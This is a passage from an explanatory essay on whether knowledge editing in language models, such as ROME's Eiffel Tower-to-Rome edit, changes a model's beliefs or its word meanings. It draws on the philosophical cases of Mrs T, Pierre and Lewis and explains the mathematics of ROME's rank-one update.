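# Whether knowledge editing in language models changes beliefs or word meanings

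## Belief change, meaning change, or neither

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a trained language model by altering its weights, without retraining it from scratch. The best-known example changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. The edited model describes a monument in Italy when prompted with "Eiffel Tower", but still places the tower in Paris when prompted about Paris. What does such a model believe, if it believes anything, and what does it mean by "Eiffel Tower"?

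A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers called weights; GPT-J, one of the models in the Eiffel Tower experiments, has about six billion. Training runs the model through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly at each step to make the token that actually came next more probable. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, stress that such models learn how words behave by prediction, whereas older systems counted which words occur together. The weights contain no list of sentences the model accepts, and what it knows shows first in the text it produces.

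Editing researchers therefore need a way to write down a single fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which introduced the editing method ROME, Meng, Bau and colleagues use a triple of subject, relation and object, such as Megan Rapinoe (subject), plays sport professionally (relation), soccer (object). To test whether a model has the fact, they turn the subject and relation into a prompt and check whether the continuation matches the object. An edit changes only the object, so that "Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris" becomes "Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome". ROME does this with a small change to the weights in a single layer.

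The split between Rome and Paris comes from *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose author tried the method mostly on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The new location appeared whenever the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower", and otherwise the model behaved as if it had not been edited. The author asks where a phrase such as "the famous tower in Paris" now points, but has no answer. The author also reports trying prompts that start from the new object and omit the subject's name on many examples, and says the edit had no effect each time. These trials were informal, and the post gives no tally.

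### Changing one's mind and changing one's words

Suppose Carla says "whales are fish" and believes whales have gills. She disagrees with zoologists about whales, and a biology book would change her mind. David says the same sentence, but he uses "fish" for anything that swims, and he knows that whales breathe air and suckle their young. A biology book would not change his mind about whales, because he has no false belief about them and only uses the word "fish" differently from zoologists.

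Their other sentences show which of them has a different belief about whales and which uses the word "fish" differently. David also calls otters and penguins fish, and he does not conclude from "whales are fish" that whales have gills. Carla does draw that conclusion, and she would find it odd to call an otter a fish. W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) illustrates how a sentence's truth depends on both the facts and the meanings of its words. "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone otherwise, and it would also be false if "killed" meant "begat". So when someone's verdict on a sentence changes, either their beliefs about the facts or the meanings of their words may have changed.

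These two speakers don't cover all the possibilities for language models. A small child may sing "whales are fish" as a line in a song and conclude nothing from it. A man with a high fever may say that whales are fish, a minute later that fish are a kind of whale, and then that there are no whales, and no account of what he thinks or means will fit everything he says.

Meng and colleagues anticipated cases like the singing child by distinguishing knowing from saying, and they name two hallmarks of knowledge. Generalization means that someone who learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should also answer "Rome" under other wordings and know that visiting the tower requires a trip to Rome. Specificity means that their beliefs about where other tourist attractions are should stay the same. These measures separate Carla from the child, but they do much less to separate Carla from David. Someone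 who has come to use "Eiffel Tower" as the name of some tower in Rome will answer "Rome" under every rewording, travel to Rome to see the tower, and still place the Louvre in Paris. By both hallmarks he knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but he has not changed his mind about the iron tower by the Seine.

### Conceptual role, holism and Quine's doubts

David and Carla could be told apart by the inferences they drew. According to conceptual role semantics, the pattern of inferences a word takes part in, its conceptual role, fixes what the word means. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, to grasp the word "brother" is to be ready to infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother". *Elenchus* (2026), a paper on building knowledge bases from dialogue, notes that a sentence's role also includes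 what the sentence rules out. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, adds the role a symbol plays inside a computer or a brain, and he counts the uses a symbol would have in other circumstances as well as its actual uses. The theory can therefore apply to a language model, and trying one prompt after another, as experimenters do, is a reasonable way to chart a role.

Some philosophers take a word's conceptual role to consist of the inferences a speaker is disposed to make, so an edit that blocks an inference changes the role. Others take it to consist of the inferences a speaker ought to make, so a model that misses that inference may still mean what everyone else means and be wrong. Gilbert Harman, whose paper comes first in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, also counts relations to things in the world as part of the role, and a model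 trained only on text has few of those.

Some inferences with "brother" seem more important to its meaning than others. Someone who denies that brothers are male seems not to have understood the word, while someone who denies that brothers usually quarrel has an unusual opinion about families. A meaning-constitutive inference, if there are any such inferences, is one that a speaker must accept, or be disposed to make, to mean a given thing by a word. Molecularists believe in a limited stock of them. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* gives the example of "chase", which a molecularist might take to mean "try to catch". Atomists hold that a word's meaning doesn't depend on any of its links to other words.

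Holism is the opposite extreme, on which a word's meaning depends on all the inferences it takes part in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) illustrates this with a chain in which "squirrel" connects to "animal", "animal" to "koala", "koala" to "Australia", and eventually every word to every other. On this view, any change of belief changes meaning, which most people find hard to accept. Someone who comes to believe that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo does not seem to have changed what they mean by "elephant". On strict holism, every successful edit changes the meaning of every word in the model, so there is no point in asking whether a particular edit changed a belief or a meaning. Many holists respond that meanings shift slightly all the time but stay similar enough for practical purposes. The question then becomes how far an edit has shifted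 a word's role. Holism is relevant to language models because the encyclopedia's routes to it include theories that equate a word's meaning with its distribution in a body of text.

Quine's doubts about analyticity are why nobody can simply list the inferences that make up a word's meaning and check an edited model against the list. Philosophers call a sentence analytic if the meanings of its words are enough to make it true, and synthetic if its truth also depends on the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) contrasts "Pediatricians are doctors" with "Pediatricians are rich". Quine found that each candidate definition of "analytic" relied on a notion just as unclear, such as synonymy or necessity, which in turn relied on analyticity. He also argued that sentences are tested against experience together, so one can keep any sentence by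 changing enough of the others, and no sentence is safe from revision. A speaker's refusal to give up "brothers are male" may therefore show only that she holds it very firmly. Likewise, if a model stops inferring "in Italy" from "in Rome", one observer may say that a word has lost part of its meaning and another that the model has lost a belief about geography, and Quine would deny that any further fact decides between them. Many philosophers disagree. Nobody will give up "there have been black dogs", yet anyone can imagine it being false, whereas a married bachelor is hard even to imagine, so analyticity seems to involve more than how firmly a sentence is held.

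"Eiffel Tower" is a proper name, and on an influential view that goes back to Saul Kripke, no description is part of a name's meaning. Someone could refuse to infer that the greatest pupil of Plato was Aristotle and still understand the name "Aristotle". If that is right, being in Paris was never part of what "Eiffel Tower" means, and the name can change its meaning only by coming to refer to something else. By contrast, some inferences plausibly are part of the meaning of relation words such as "located in".

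### Four readings of an edited model

Carla's case corresponds to the belief-change reading, on which the edited model means the same by its words as before but has a new belief, perhaps without drawing all its consequences. Much of the technical literature assumes this reading. For example, *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) treats editing as a problem of rational belief revision. David's case corresponds to the meaning-change reading, on which the model uses a word in a new sense, so the new sentence does not contradict what it believed before. On the verbal-habit reading, the edit changed only which words follow certain prompts, as with the child and the song, and any old belief remains. On the no-determinate-content reading, the model is like the man with the fever, and its edited state is too incoherent for us to correctly ascribe any particular belief or meaning to it.

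"Belief" here means a stable state that shows in what a model answers and infers, with no claim about consciousness. Some would deny that models have beliefs even in this sense. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, describes and argues against the view that a model only strings words together from learned probabilities. People who hold that view will regard all of a model's output as verbal habit, before and after any edit. They can still ask whether an edited fact behaves as well as the model's ordinary facts, and most of the evidence on editing bears on that comparison.

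The readings are worth distinguishing only if they lead to different predictions. The test below is this report's proposal, not an established protocol in the editing literature. It uses four kinds of prompt.

Paraphrases put the edited fact in other words ("Where does the Eiffel Tower stand?"). Entailed facts are those that must hold given the edited fact and other facts the model has. What counts as entailed depends on what one holds fixed. If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, combining it with "Rome is in Italy" implies that the tower is in Italy, while combining it with "the Eiffel Tower is in France" implies that Rome is in France. *EVEDIT* (2024), a paper on the limits of what an edit should change, calls the existing knowledge that stays true throughout an edit the "deduction anchor". Quine held that changing one sentence forces changes elsewhere but leaves much latitude about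 where. A fair test uses only consequences that hold under any sensible choice of anchor. These include the tower's country, but not who built it or for which occasion, because the edit doesn't specify whether the tower moved to Rome or always stood there.

Control subjects are unedited subjects that the experimenter tests with the same relation word. Suppose an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but not in Italy, and the experimenter then tests it on the Trevi Fountain. If the model still infers "the Trevi Fountain is in Italy" from "the Trevi Fountain is in Rome", the words "in Rome" carry their usual inferences and the failure is confined to the edited subject. If this inference also fails, either the edit has changed how the model uses "in" or "Rome", or the model did not draw such inferences even before the edit. The specificity measure of Meng and colleagues is a precedent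 because it also tests subjects that an edit should leave alone, but it checks whether facts about them have changed, not whether the model still draws an inference.

Finally, varied prompts keep the fact the same but change the topic, the length of the text, and whether the text uses the name or only a description. Length deserves particular care because *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, which scored edited models on longer passages, found that its scores were barely related to the usual scores on short completions.

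All four need a pre-edit baseline, in which the same model answers the same questions before the edit. If a model never connected Paris with France, its failure to connect Rome with Italy is not evidence about the edit. An unedited model that puts the tower in both Paris and France may still have learned the two facts separately, without deriving one from the other, because its training text contained both many times. The LessWrong post makes a similar point, that what people see as one fact may be several facts for this kind of model. A better baseline uses an invented subject. For example, one can tell the unedited model in the prompt that a certain Halvorsen Library is in Rome and ask which country the library is in. Since no training text can have contained the answer, a correct reply is evidence of an inference. Descriptions need a baseline as well, because if the unedited model does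 not treat "the iron lattice tower that opened in 1889" as the Eiffel Tower, its answers about that description are not evidence about the edit.

Given the baseline, the table below shows what each reading predicts. Meaning change has two rows because either the subject's name or the relation word may have the new sense.

| Reading | Paraphrases | Entailed facts | Control subjects | Varied prompts |
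|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief change | New object under all wordings | Mostly follow, with lapses here and there | Inferences as before the edit | New object even where the prompt only describes the subject |
| Meaning change, subject's name | New object wherever the name appears | Follow for sentences that use the name | Inferences as before the edit | Descriptions without the name keep the old object |
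| Meaning change, relation word | New object wherever the relation word appears | Inferences that went with the old sense fail | Fail in the same way | Same pattern in any prompt that uses the word |
| Verbal habit | New object in wordings close to the edited sentence | Stay as they were before the edit | Inferences as before the edit | Old object returns when the trigger words are missing |
| No determinate content | New, old and unrelated objects, in no order | Some new, some old, some neither | Unaffected, or erratic if the damage is wide | Answers turn on irrelevant details |

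The rows for a changed name and for verbal habit are the easiest to confuse, because in both the model still places the tower in Paris as long as the prompt avoids its name. Entailed facts distinguish them. If "Eiffel Tower" has become the name of something in Rome, prompts that use the name should also produce related facts, such as that the tower is in Italy and that visitors hear Italian in the streets around it. A verbal habit produces the word "Rome" and little more, and may produce it even where it makes no sense. The LessWrong post describes such a case from another project, in which a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome was given a prompt that mentioned the Louvre and then asked where Barack Obama is from. The model completed it with "Rome".

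It is also hard to tell whether an edited model has a belief but misses some of its consequences, or has only a verbal habit. People often miss consequences of what they believe, so a few failures prove little. The baseline excludes failures that the model would have shown anyway, but it doesn't establish how many remaining failures would rule out belief. The further the model's performance on the edited subject falls below its performance on an invented subject introduced in the prompt, the weaker the case for belief change.

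A failure confined to the edited subject is fairly clear evidence against a new sense for the relation word. Conceptual role semantics treats a word's meaning as its stable contribution to the inferences of all the sentences in which it occurs, and a sense of "located in" that applied only to the Eiffel Tower would hardly be a contribution of that kind. A defender of the meaning-change view could reply that the word has become ambiguous, as "bank" is, with one sense reserved for one subject. The model's output doesn't refute this outright, but the same reply could turn any isolated error into a new meaning, including David's if he had made the remark about whales and kept calling everything else by its usual name.

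## Human precedents: Mrs T, Pierre and Lewis

People can also keep saying a sentence when the inferences that normally go with it fail, and philosophers argued about what such people believe decades before anyone edited a language model. Three of their cases are useful here because the inferences fail for different reasons. Mrs T has forgotten the surrounding facts. Pierre does not know that two names refer to the same city. David Lewis, writing about himself, had all the facts he needed but had never thought about them together.

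### Mrs T

Mrs T worked for the philosopher Stephen Stich's family when he was a child. As a young woman she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her. In her seventies she began to forget recent events, then the difference between the Senate and the House, and later what a president does and who George Washington was. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich (1983) reconstructs a conversation from some weeks before her death, which he admits is somewhat idealised. When asked what had happened to McKinley, she still answered "McKinley was assassinated", but she could not say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or what dying is.

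Nearly everyone Stich asked said that Mrs T did not believe that McKinley was assassinated. He agrees, because nobody can believe this without any idea of what an assassination is. He uses the case against a theory on which a belief is a sentence stored in the brain, and which belief it is depends on what it would cause in combination with other stored sentences. Stich supposes that the illness erased almost all of Mrs T's other sentences but left the one about McKinley's assassination intact. If someone could restore "assassinated people die", she would conclude again that McKinley is dead. The theory therefore implies that she still has the belief. Since people ordinarily judge that she does not, Stich concludes that they also consider which other beliefs a person actually has.

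Stich says that in her last weeks Mrs T did not believe that McKinley was assassinated. When philosophers ask him what the content of her belief is, he replies that the question makes no sense until someone defines "content". In his view, everyday psychology has no notion of a "content" that a belief possesses. We describe other people's beliefs with sentences of our own, and sometimes we have no suitable sentence. So he isn't quite claiming that her state has no determinate content, and his point about describing beliefs doesn't imply that her mind was too confused for any description to fit.

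Mrs T's case is closer to indeterminate earlier in her illness. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, the next chapter of *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stich asks when she stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated. He finds no such moment, because her state gradually became less like that belief. He therefore proposes that when we say someone believes something, we mean they are in a state similar to the one that would normally lead us to assert it ourselves. Two states can be similar in their causes and effects, in the beliefs that surround them, or in what the person's words refer to. Which similarity matters most depends on the context.

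Stich's variation on the case shows how much belief attribution depends on context. Suppose someone tells Mrs T that her husband is receiving electric shocks, and that she can stop them by pressing a red button if McKinley was assassinated and a green one if he was not. She rushes to the red button. It is now very hard to deny that she does so because she believes McKinley was assassinated. Her choice depends on inferences she can still make, so it doesn't matter that she has forgotten what death is.

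So Stich sets no number of failed inferences at which belief ends. The losses do not seem to count equally either. When he denies that Mrs T has the belief, he mentions only what she has forgotten about assassination and death, and forgetting George Washington would hardly have been enough by itself. A molecularist could say that the belief disappeared when she lost the step from "assassinated" to "dead", and that the rest of her decline was irrelevant. Stich would reply that the judgment depends on why we are asking, even when the person's state stays the same. His example is a child, Alice, who can recite E = mc² but knows almost no physics. Quiz show producers choosing questions for her will say that she knows it, while someone who needs her to solve a problem with the equation will say that she doesn't.

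At the end of her illness, Mrs T comes closest to fitting the verbal-habit reading, because she can still say the sentence but no longer has the belief. Unlike the child singing that whales are fish, she would regain the belief if her other memories returned. In the middle of her illness, she fits a mild form of the no-determinate-content reading. Her answers are not incoherent, but there may be no fact about whether she holds this one belief. She never fits the meaning-change reading, since she doesn't use the word "assassinated" in a new way.

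### Fodor's reply

Stich used Mrs T to argue for a kind of holism. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who wanted to build a science of beliefs and desires, attacked holism in *Psychosemantics* (1987). According to Jacob's *Coping with informational atomism* (2020), Fodor was hostile to holism because he thought it threatened psychological laws and led to relativism.

Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, quote and answer Fodor's argument. Fodor takes holism to be the view that a belief's content depends on everything the believer considers relevant to whether it is true. On this definition, if two people think that Maria Callas sang better than Renata Tebaldi, but only one of them counts a certain critic's opinion as evidence, their beliefs differ in content. Since people nearly always disagree somewhere about what is relevant to what, two people would have the same belief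 only by accident, and no psychological law could apply to both.

Fodor accepts that holism, if true, leaves no hope for his science of beliefs. He finds the arguments that lead from holism to doubts about content profound and disturbing, though inconclusive, and he claims only a "Scotch verdict" against them, meaning that the case is not proven. But he rejects Stich's idea that people can more or less share a belief. A scale of more and less, he objects, needs someone at the top who believes the thing fully, and holism gives no way to choose between the person who trusts the critic and the one who does not.

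Jones and colleagues reply that no holist they know of holds the view Fodor attacks. Stich requires only that two people's surrounding beliefs be similar, so both admirers of Callas believe that she was better, and nobody has to decide which of them is the true believer. They compare belief to biological species. The further back one traces the ancestors of today's echidnas, the less they resemble echidnas, and no particular animal was the first, but biologists still find the category useful. The reply works for Mrs T, because the verdict that she lacks the belief requires only that some other beliefs be necessary for it. Jones and colleagues admit that a graded notion of belief has its own problem, since it is unclear how a law about people who believe something should apply to someone who almost believes it.

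Fodor could also accept the verdict on Mrs T without becoming a holist. His own theory ties a word's meaning to its causes. He argues that "proton" means proton if protons reliably cause people to use the word, whatever inferences lead them there. Somebody who thinks protons are alive can therefore still have the concept of a proton. Mrs T presumably could not have recognised an assassination, so this condition gives Fodor no reason to say that her word kept its meaning.

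Jones and colleagues test the theory with islanders who find a working proton detector washed up on the shore. Their priest declares that its red light signals the presence of a mischievous god called Jaf, and from then on protons reliably cause the islanders to think "Jaf". Fodor's condition implies that "Jaf" now means proton, which seems absurd, because none of the islanders' inferences about Jaf concern protons. The reviewers allow that Fodor might accept this result. Most people would probably conclude, as they do about Mrs T, that inferences matter to meaning. The example does not address Fodor's general case against conceptual role semantics, which he later made with Ernest Lepore.

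### Pierre

Saul Kripke's "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979) describes a case without memory loss. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French, hears that London is attractive, and sincerely says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translating, and comes to say "London is not pretty". He still assents to the French sentence and never learns that "Londres" and "London" name the same city.

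Kripke relies on two principles that seem hard to deny. The first is that a normal speaker who sincerely and reflectively assents to a sentence believes what it says. The second is that if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into any other language is also true. The first principle implies that Pierre believes London is not pretty. Together, the two principles imply that he also believes London is pretty.

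Pierre seems to use both names with their ordinary meanings. He learned "London" as his neighbours did and applies it to the city they all live in. His French was as good as anyone's before he left, and learning English did not alter it. Saying that the names have different senses for him because he connects them with different descriptions does not fully explain such cases. As Philosophy News points out in its summary of Kripke's article, a person can connect the same description with two names and still not realise that they name one thing. Kripke also has a version with a single name in one language. Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and later of a politician called Paderewski, and wrongly assumes that they are two men. He will say both that Paderewski had musical talent and that Paderewski had none.

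Plain irrationality doesn't explain Pierre's beliefs either. Someone who believes a thing and its opposite has normally made a mistake that they could find by logic. Pierre may be an excellent logician who would never accept a contradiction, but he doesn't know that Londres is London, and he can't learn this geographical fact by logic alone.

The remaining options are no better. If Pierre has only the English belief, he has given up a view he still expresses in French. If he has only the French belief, he lacks a belief that his neighbours hold on the same evidence and express in the same words. If he has neither, both objections apply. Kripke, quoted in Futility Closet's *Twin Cities* (2010), complains that each possibility leads to something "either plainly false or downright contradictory", although together they seem to cover every case.

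*Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues that nothing justifies crediting Pierre with either belief, and that there is some reason to think he has neither. Graeme Forbes (1994), in an abstract reproduced by Logic Museum, holds that the puzzle is only about how other people should report a confused person's beliefs. If Forbes is right, we may know everything about how Pierre would respond in either language and still have no good English sentence of the form "Pierre believes that London is...". Similarly, we could know all of an edited model's answers and find that "Does it believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome?" is a bad question.

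Taken at face value, Pierre fits the belief-change reading, since his words keep their meanings, his beliefs are real, and some consequences are missing. One missing inference is enough to create the puzzle, and further ones would not solve it. Suppose Pierre believes, in French, that if New York is pretty then London is too, and an English neighbour convinces him that New York is pretty. He will conclude that Londres is pretty but still deny that London is. However many such failures we added, they would give us no reason to deny that he has his French belief, because they all involve inferring from one name to the other.

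Once Pierre learns that Londres is London, he will give up one of his two opinions. This suggests a test for a model that answers "Rome" when a prompt names the Eiffel Tower and "Paris" when it only describes it. The experimenter can add to the prompt that the name and the description refer to the same tower. If the model, like Pierre, has conflicting beliefs because it hasn't made that connection, it should then settle on one city for both. If it only has a verbal habit of saying "Rome" after the name, its answers should stay the same. The result would need some caution, since a model may simply go along with whatever its prompt asserts.

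### Lewis's street and railroad

David Lewis once held three beliefs that could not all be true, and he didn't have Pierre's excuse. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), he recalls thinking that Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. If the street is within 20 degrees of east-west and the railroad is within 20 degrees of the street's direction, the railroad is at most 40 degrees from east-west, and so at least 50 degrees from north-south.

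In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, but Lewis did not believe every sentence. He explains this by saying that his beliefs were split into overlapping fragments that guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about the street, another contained the belief about the railroad, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and no fragment contained all three beliefs, so he never believed their conjunction. When the fragments came together, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

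On this picture, an edited model really has the new belief, as on the belief-change reading, but it also keeps the old one, as on the verbal-habit reading. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model uses one fragment, which places the tower in Rome, when a prompt contains the tower's name, and another, which places it in Paris, when the prompt is about Paris.

The fragment view is easier to refute than it may look. Lewis's fragments were coherent, so a belief's consequences should hold within its own fragment. A model whose "Eiffel Tower" fragment contains both "the tower is in Rome" and "Rome is in Italy" should place the tower in Italy whenever a prompt uses the name. If it doesn't, a defender can suppose that "Rome is in Italy" belongs to another fragment, and can do the same for each new failure. Eventually every prompt has its own fragment, and the view no longer differs from the verbal-habit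 reading. No exact number of failures refutes the fragment view, but failures within one topic and one wording count against it much more than failures between topics.

### In-between believing

Both the fragment view and the no-determinate-content reading assume that a mixed pattern of behaviour needs a special diagnosis. Eric Schwitzgebel, in "In-Between Believing" (2001), thinks such patterns are ordinary. For example, a man who is slowly forgetting his college roommate's surname may at some stage recognise it on a list but be unable to produce it himself. Schwitzgebel thinks neither "yes" nor "no" accurately answers whether the man believes that this was the roommate's name. On his account, to believe something is to have a range of dispositions. The man has some of them and lacks others, and we describe his state by saying which ones he has.

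This state is different from being unsure, since the man doesn't think it 60 percent likely that his roommate had that name. It also differs from Stich's similarity view, on which Mrs T's state gradually stops being about McKinley's assassination. In Schwitzgebel's case, it is clear which proposition is at issue, and the man partly believes it.

Unlike the fragment view, Schwitzgebel's account does not require two complete beliefs behind two sets of answers, and unlike the no-determinate-content reading, it treats a mixed state as something we can describe exactly. On his account, an edited model that gives the tower's new city under every wording but almost never its new country would be in between believing and not believing that the tower is in Rome. But this verdict fits nearly any mixture of answers, so experiments can hardly count against it. The fragment view at least predicts where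 the failures should fall. Schwitzgebel's account is therefore most plausible for a model whose failures follow no clear boundary but are too few or too regular to make its answers incoherent. It also sets no number of failures at which belief ends, because each loss only moves a person further from the clear cases of belief.

### Gradual loss and a single sudden change

Mrs T's decline took years, whereas an edit changes one fact immediately. Stich describes two imaginary cases of sudden change, and their outcomes differ from hers.

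Stich describes a series of men, Dave 1 to Dave 9, whose ability to infer breaks down overnight while their stored sentences stay the same. Dave 1 can no longer chain conditionals together. Dave 2 also has trouble reasoning with "either... or". Dave 8 affirms "if it's raining, then I should take my umbrella" and knows that it is raining, but doesn't conclude that he should take his umbrella. Stich is strongly inclined to say that Dave 8 no longer believes the conditional. He finds no exact point in the series where belief stops, so sudden loss does not produce a sharper threshold than gradual loss. However, the Daves' trouble affects every subject they think about, so a model with the same trouble would also fail on control subjects.

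Stich's other case is closer to an edit. Paul, a contemporary of ours, suddenly acquires one sentence from a scientific theory of the distant future, "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers". He sometimes says it but can do nothing else with it, and Stich thinks this hardly counts as a belief. Paul can't use the sentence because he has none of the others it would combine with, and the same is true of Mrs T. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome still has "Rome is in Italy" and may use it correctly for every other Roman monument. If it fails to conclude that the tower is in Italy, the cause is not missing knowledge. On Stich's measures, the model's state has more of the usual related beliefs around it than Mrs T's does, but its causes and effects are less like those of an ordinary belief.

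When Mrs T has lost a fact, she says that she doesn't remember it, so her remaining beliefs do not conflict. An edit that fails to spread through a model, by contrast, leaves the old answers in place beside the new one. People often have similar inconsistencies after learning something surprising, but they revise their other beliefs as these come to mind, as Lewis eventually did with the railroad. An edited model's weights stay fixed after the edit, so it can make such revisions only within a single prompt, and the inconsistency can be permanent.

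A single change is also usually too small to give a name a new bearer. Stich describes an FBI agent who hears a dying man name his killer as Boris Nogoodnik, then follows a trail of planted clues to a different Boris Nogoodnik. Although the agent got the name from a man speaking of the real killer, we judge that his belief is about the other Boris, because nearly everything else he believes about the killer fits that man. The Eiffel Tower edit changes one fact but leaves the iron lattice, the opening in 1889 and the engineer's name as they were. These still fit the tower in Paris and no tower in Rome. Unless an edit also disturbs many of them, Stich's case supports the view that the model's name still refers to the tower in Paris, and that "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is false when the model says it, just as it is when we do.

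## How ROME and MEMIT edit a fact

An edit makes a small change to a matrix of the model's weights, and the arithmetic of that change largely determines which of the model's answers can change. Meng and colleagues designed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test a hypothesis about how models recall facts, so their method begins with an experiment on an unedited model.

Their main model, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion weights and is a transformer, the design most current language models use. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through 48 layers. Each layer adds two contributions to a token's vector. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The second comes from a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final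 token determines the probabilities for the next token.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". In the first run, the experimenters record the hidden state of each token after each layer, which is a vector. In the second run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. This removes much of the information about which building the sentence concerns, so the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one hidden state to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried information needed for the answer. The rise in probability is the state's indirect effect. The experimenters repeat the third run for every token and every layer.

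Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly, Meng and colleagues found that noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, around layer 15, raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points, almost half of what the noise had removed. States near the top of the network at the last token of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them.

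They then restored the feed-forward and attention contributions separately, across ten neighbouring layers at a time because restoring a single layer did almost nothing. At the last subject token, restoring the feed-forward layers recovered 6.6 points and restoring attention recovered 1.6. When they froze the feed-forward layers at their noisy values, restoring a hidden state in the lowest layers lost its effect, which suggests that the middle feed-forward layers turn information about the subject into the answer.

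Some prompts differed from the average pattern. The decisive token was "Windows" in the prompt about Windows Media Player and "Mitsubishi" in the one about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. In other prompts, no token of the subject stood out.

Based on these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that when the model reaches the end of a subject's name, the middle feed-forward layers receive a vector that encodes the subject and add vectors that encode its properties. Attention in the higher layers would later copy this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

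### Feed-forward layers as memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea that these layers store information. A feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. Each row of the first matrix is a "key", which responds to some pattern in the text so far. Each key has a matching "value" in the second matrix, a vector that makes certain next words more likely. The stronger a key's response, the more of its value the layer adds to its output.

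Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. Some patterns were shallow, such as text ending in "substitutes", and others concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows. The evidence on values was weaker. Even in the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word that followed its key's strongest example only about 3.5% of the time, although chance would give 0.0004%.

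A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from every individual value's top prediction. So the layers do not store each fact in its own slot. Researchers still use the key-value picture, but *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents it only as "one interpretation" of these layers.

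ROME instead treats the whole second matrix as one memory, in which a key is the complete pattern of activations entering the matrix rather than a single row.

### Deriving the update

Call the second matrix of one middle layer W. Let k be the vector of activations that enters W at the last token of some subject, and let v be the vector that W should return for it, so that Wk is approximately v. Put all the stored keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best possible fit, so that it minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

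W(KKᵀ) = VKᵀ,

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The product KKᵀ is called C. It records which directions the stored keys use and how heavily. Nobody has a list of all the keys, so the experimenters estimate C by running the model on text from Wikipedia.

To insert a fact, the editor picks a key k* for the subject and a value v* for the new fact, and looks for a new matrix W′ that fits the old keys and values as well as possible while satisfying W′k* = v* exactly. The standard tool for such a problem is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ with one entry for each row of W. It changes the previous equation to

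W′C = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ.

Subtracting the equation for W from this one leaves (W′ − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ. Multiplying by C⁻¹, the inverse of C, gives the ROME update:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

Putting this into the requirement W′k* = v* fixes the multiplier:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The numerator is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the layer returns now, and the denominator is a single number. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

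The choice of k* and v* determines what the edit changes about the subject. To get k*, the experimenters place 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name and average the activations at its last token, without using the relation. To get v*, they search for a layer output at that token that makes the model as likely as possible to complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome". A second term in the search keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes the tower as the same kind of thing.

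Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model computes its response to "Eiffel Tower" before it processes the question that follows. It therefore gets roughly the same v* whether the question is about the tower's city, height or engineer, and later layers have to extract the relevant part. This may be why an edited model can output "Rome" where the word makes no sense, as in the prompt that mentioned the Louvre and then asked about Barack Obama.

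### A toy case

A memory whose keys and values are pairs of numbers can show how far an edit reaches. A matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) turns the vector (x, y) into (ax + by, cx + dy). Let W and C both be the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which leaves every vector unchanged. Let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1).

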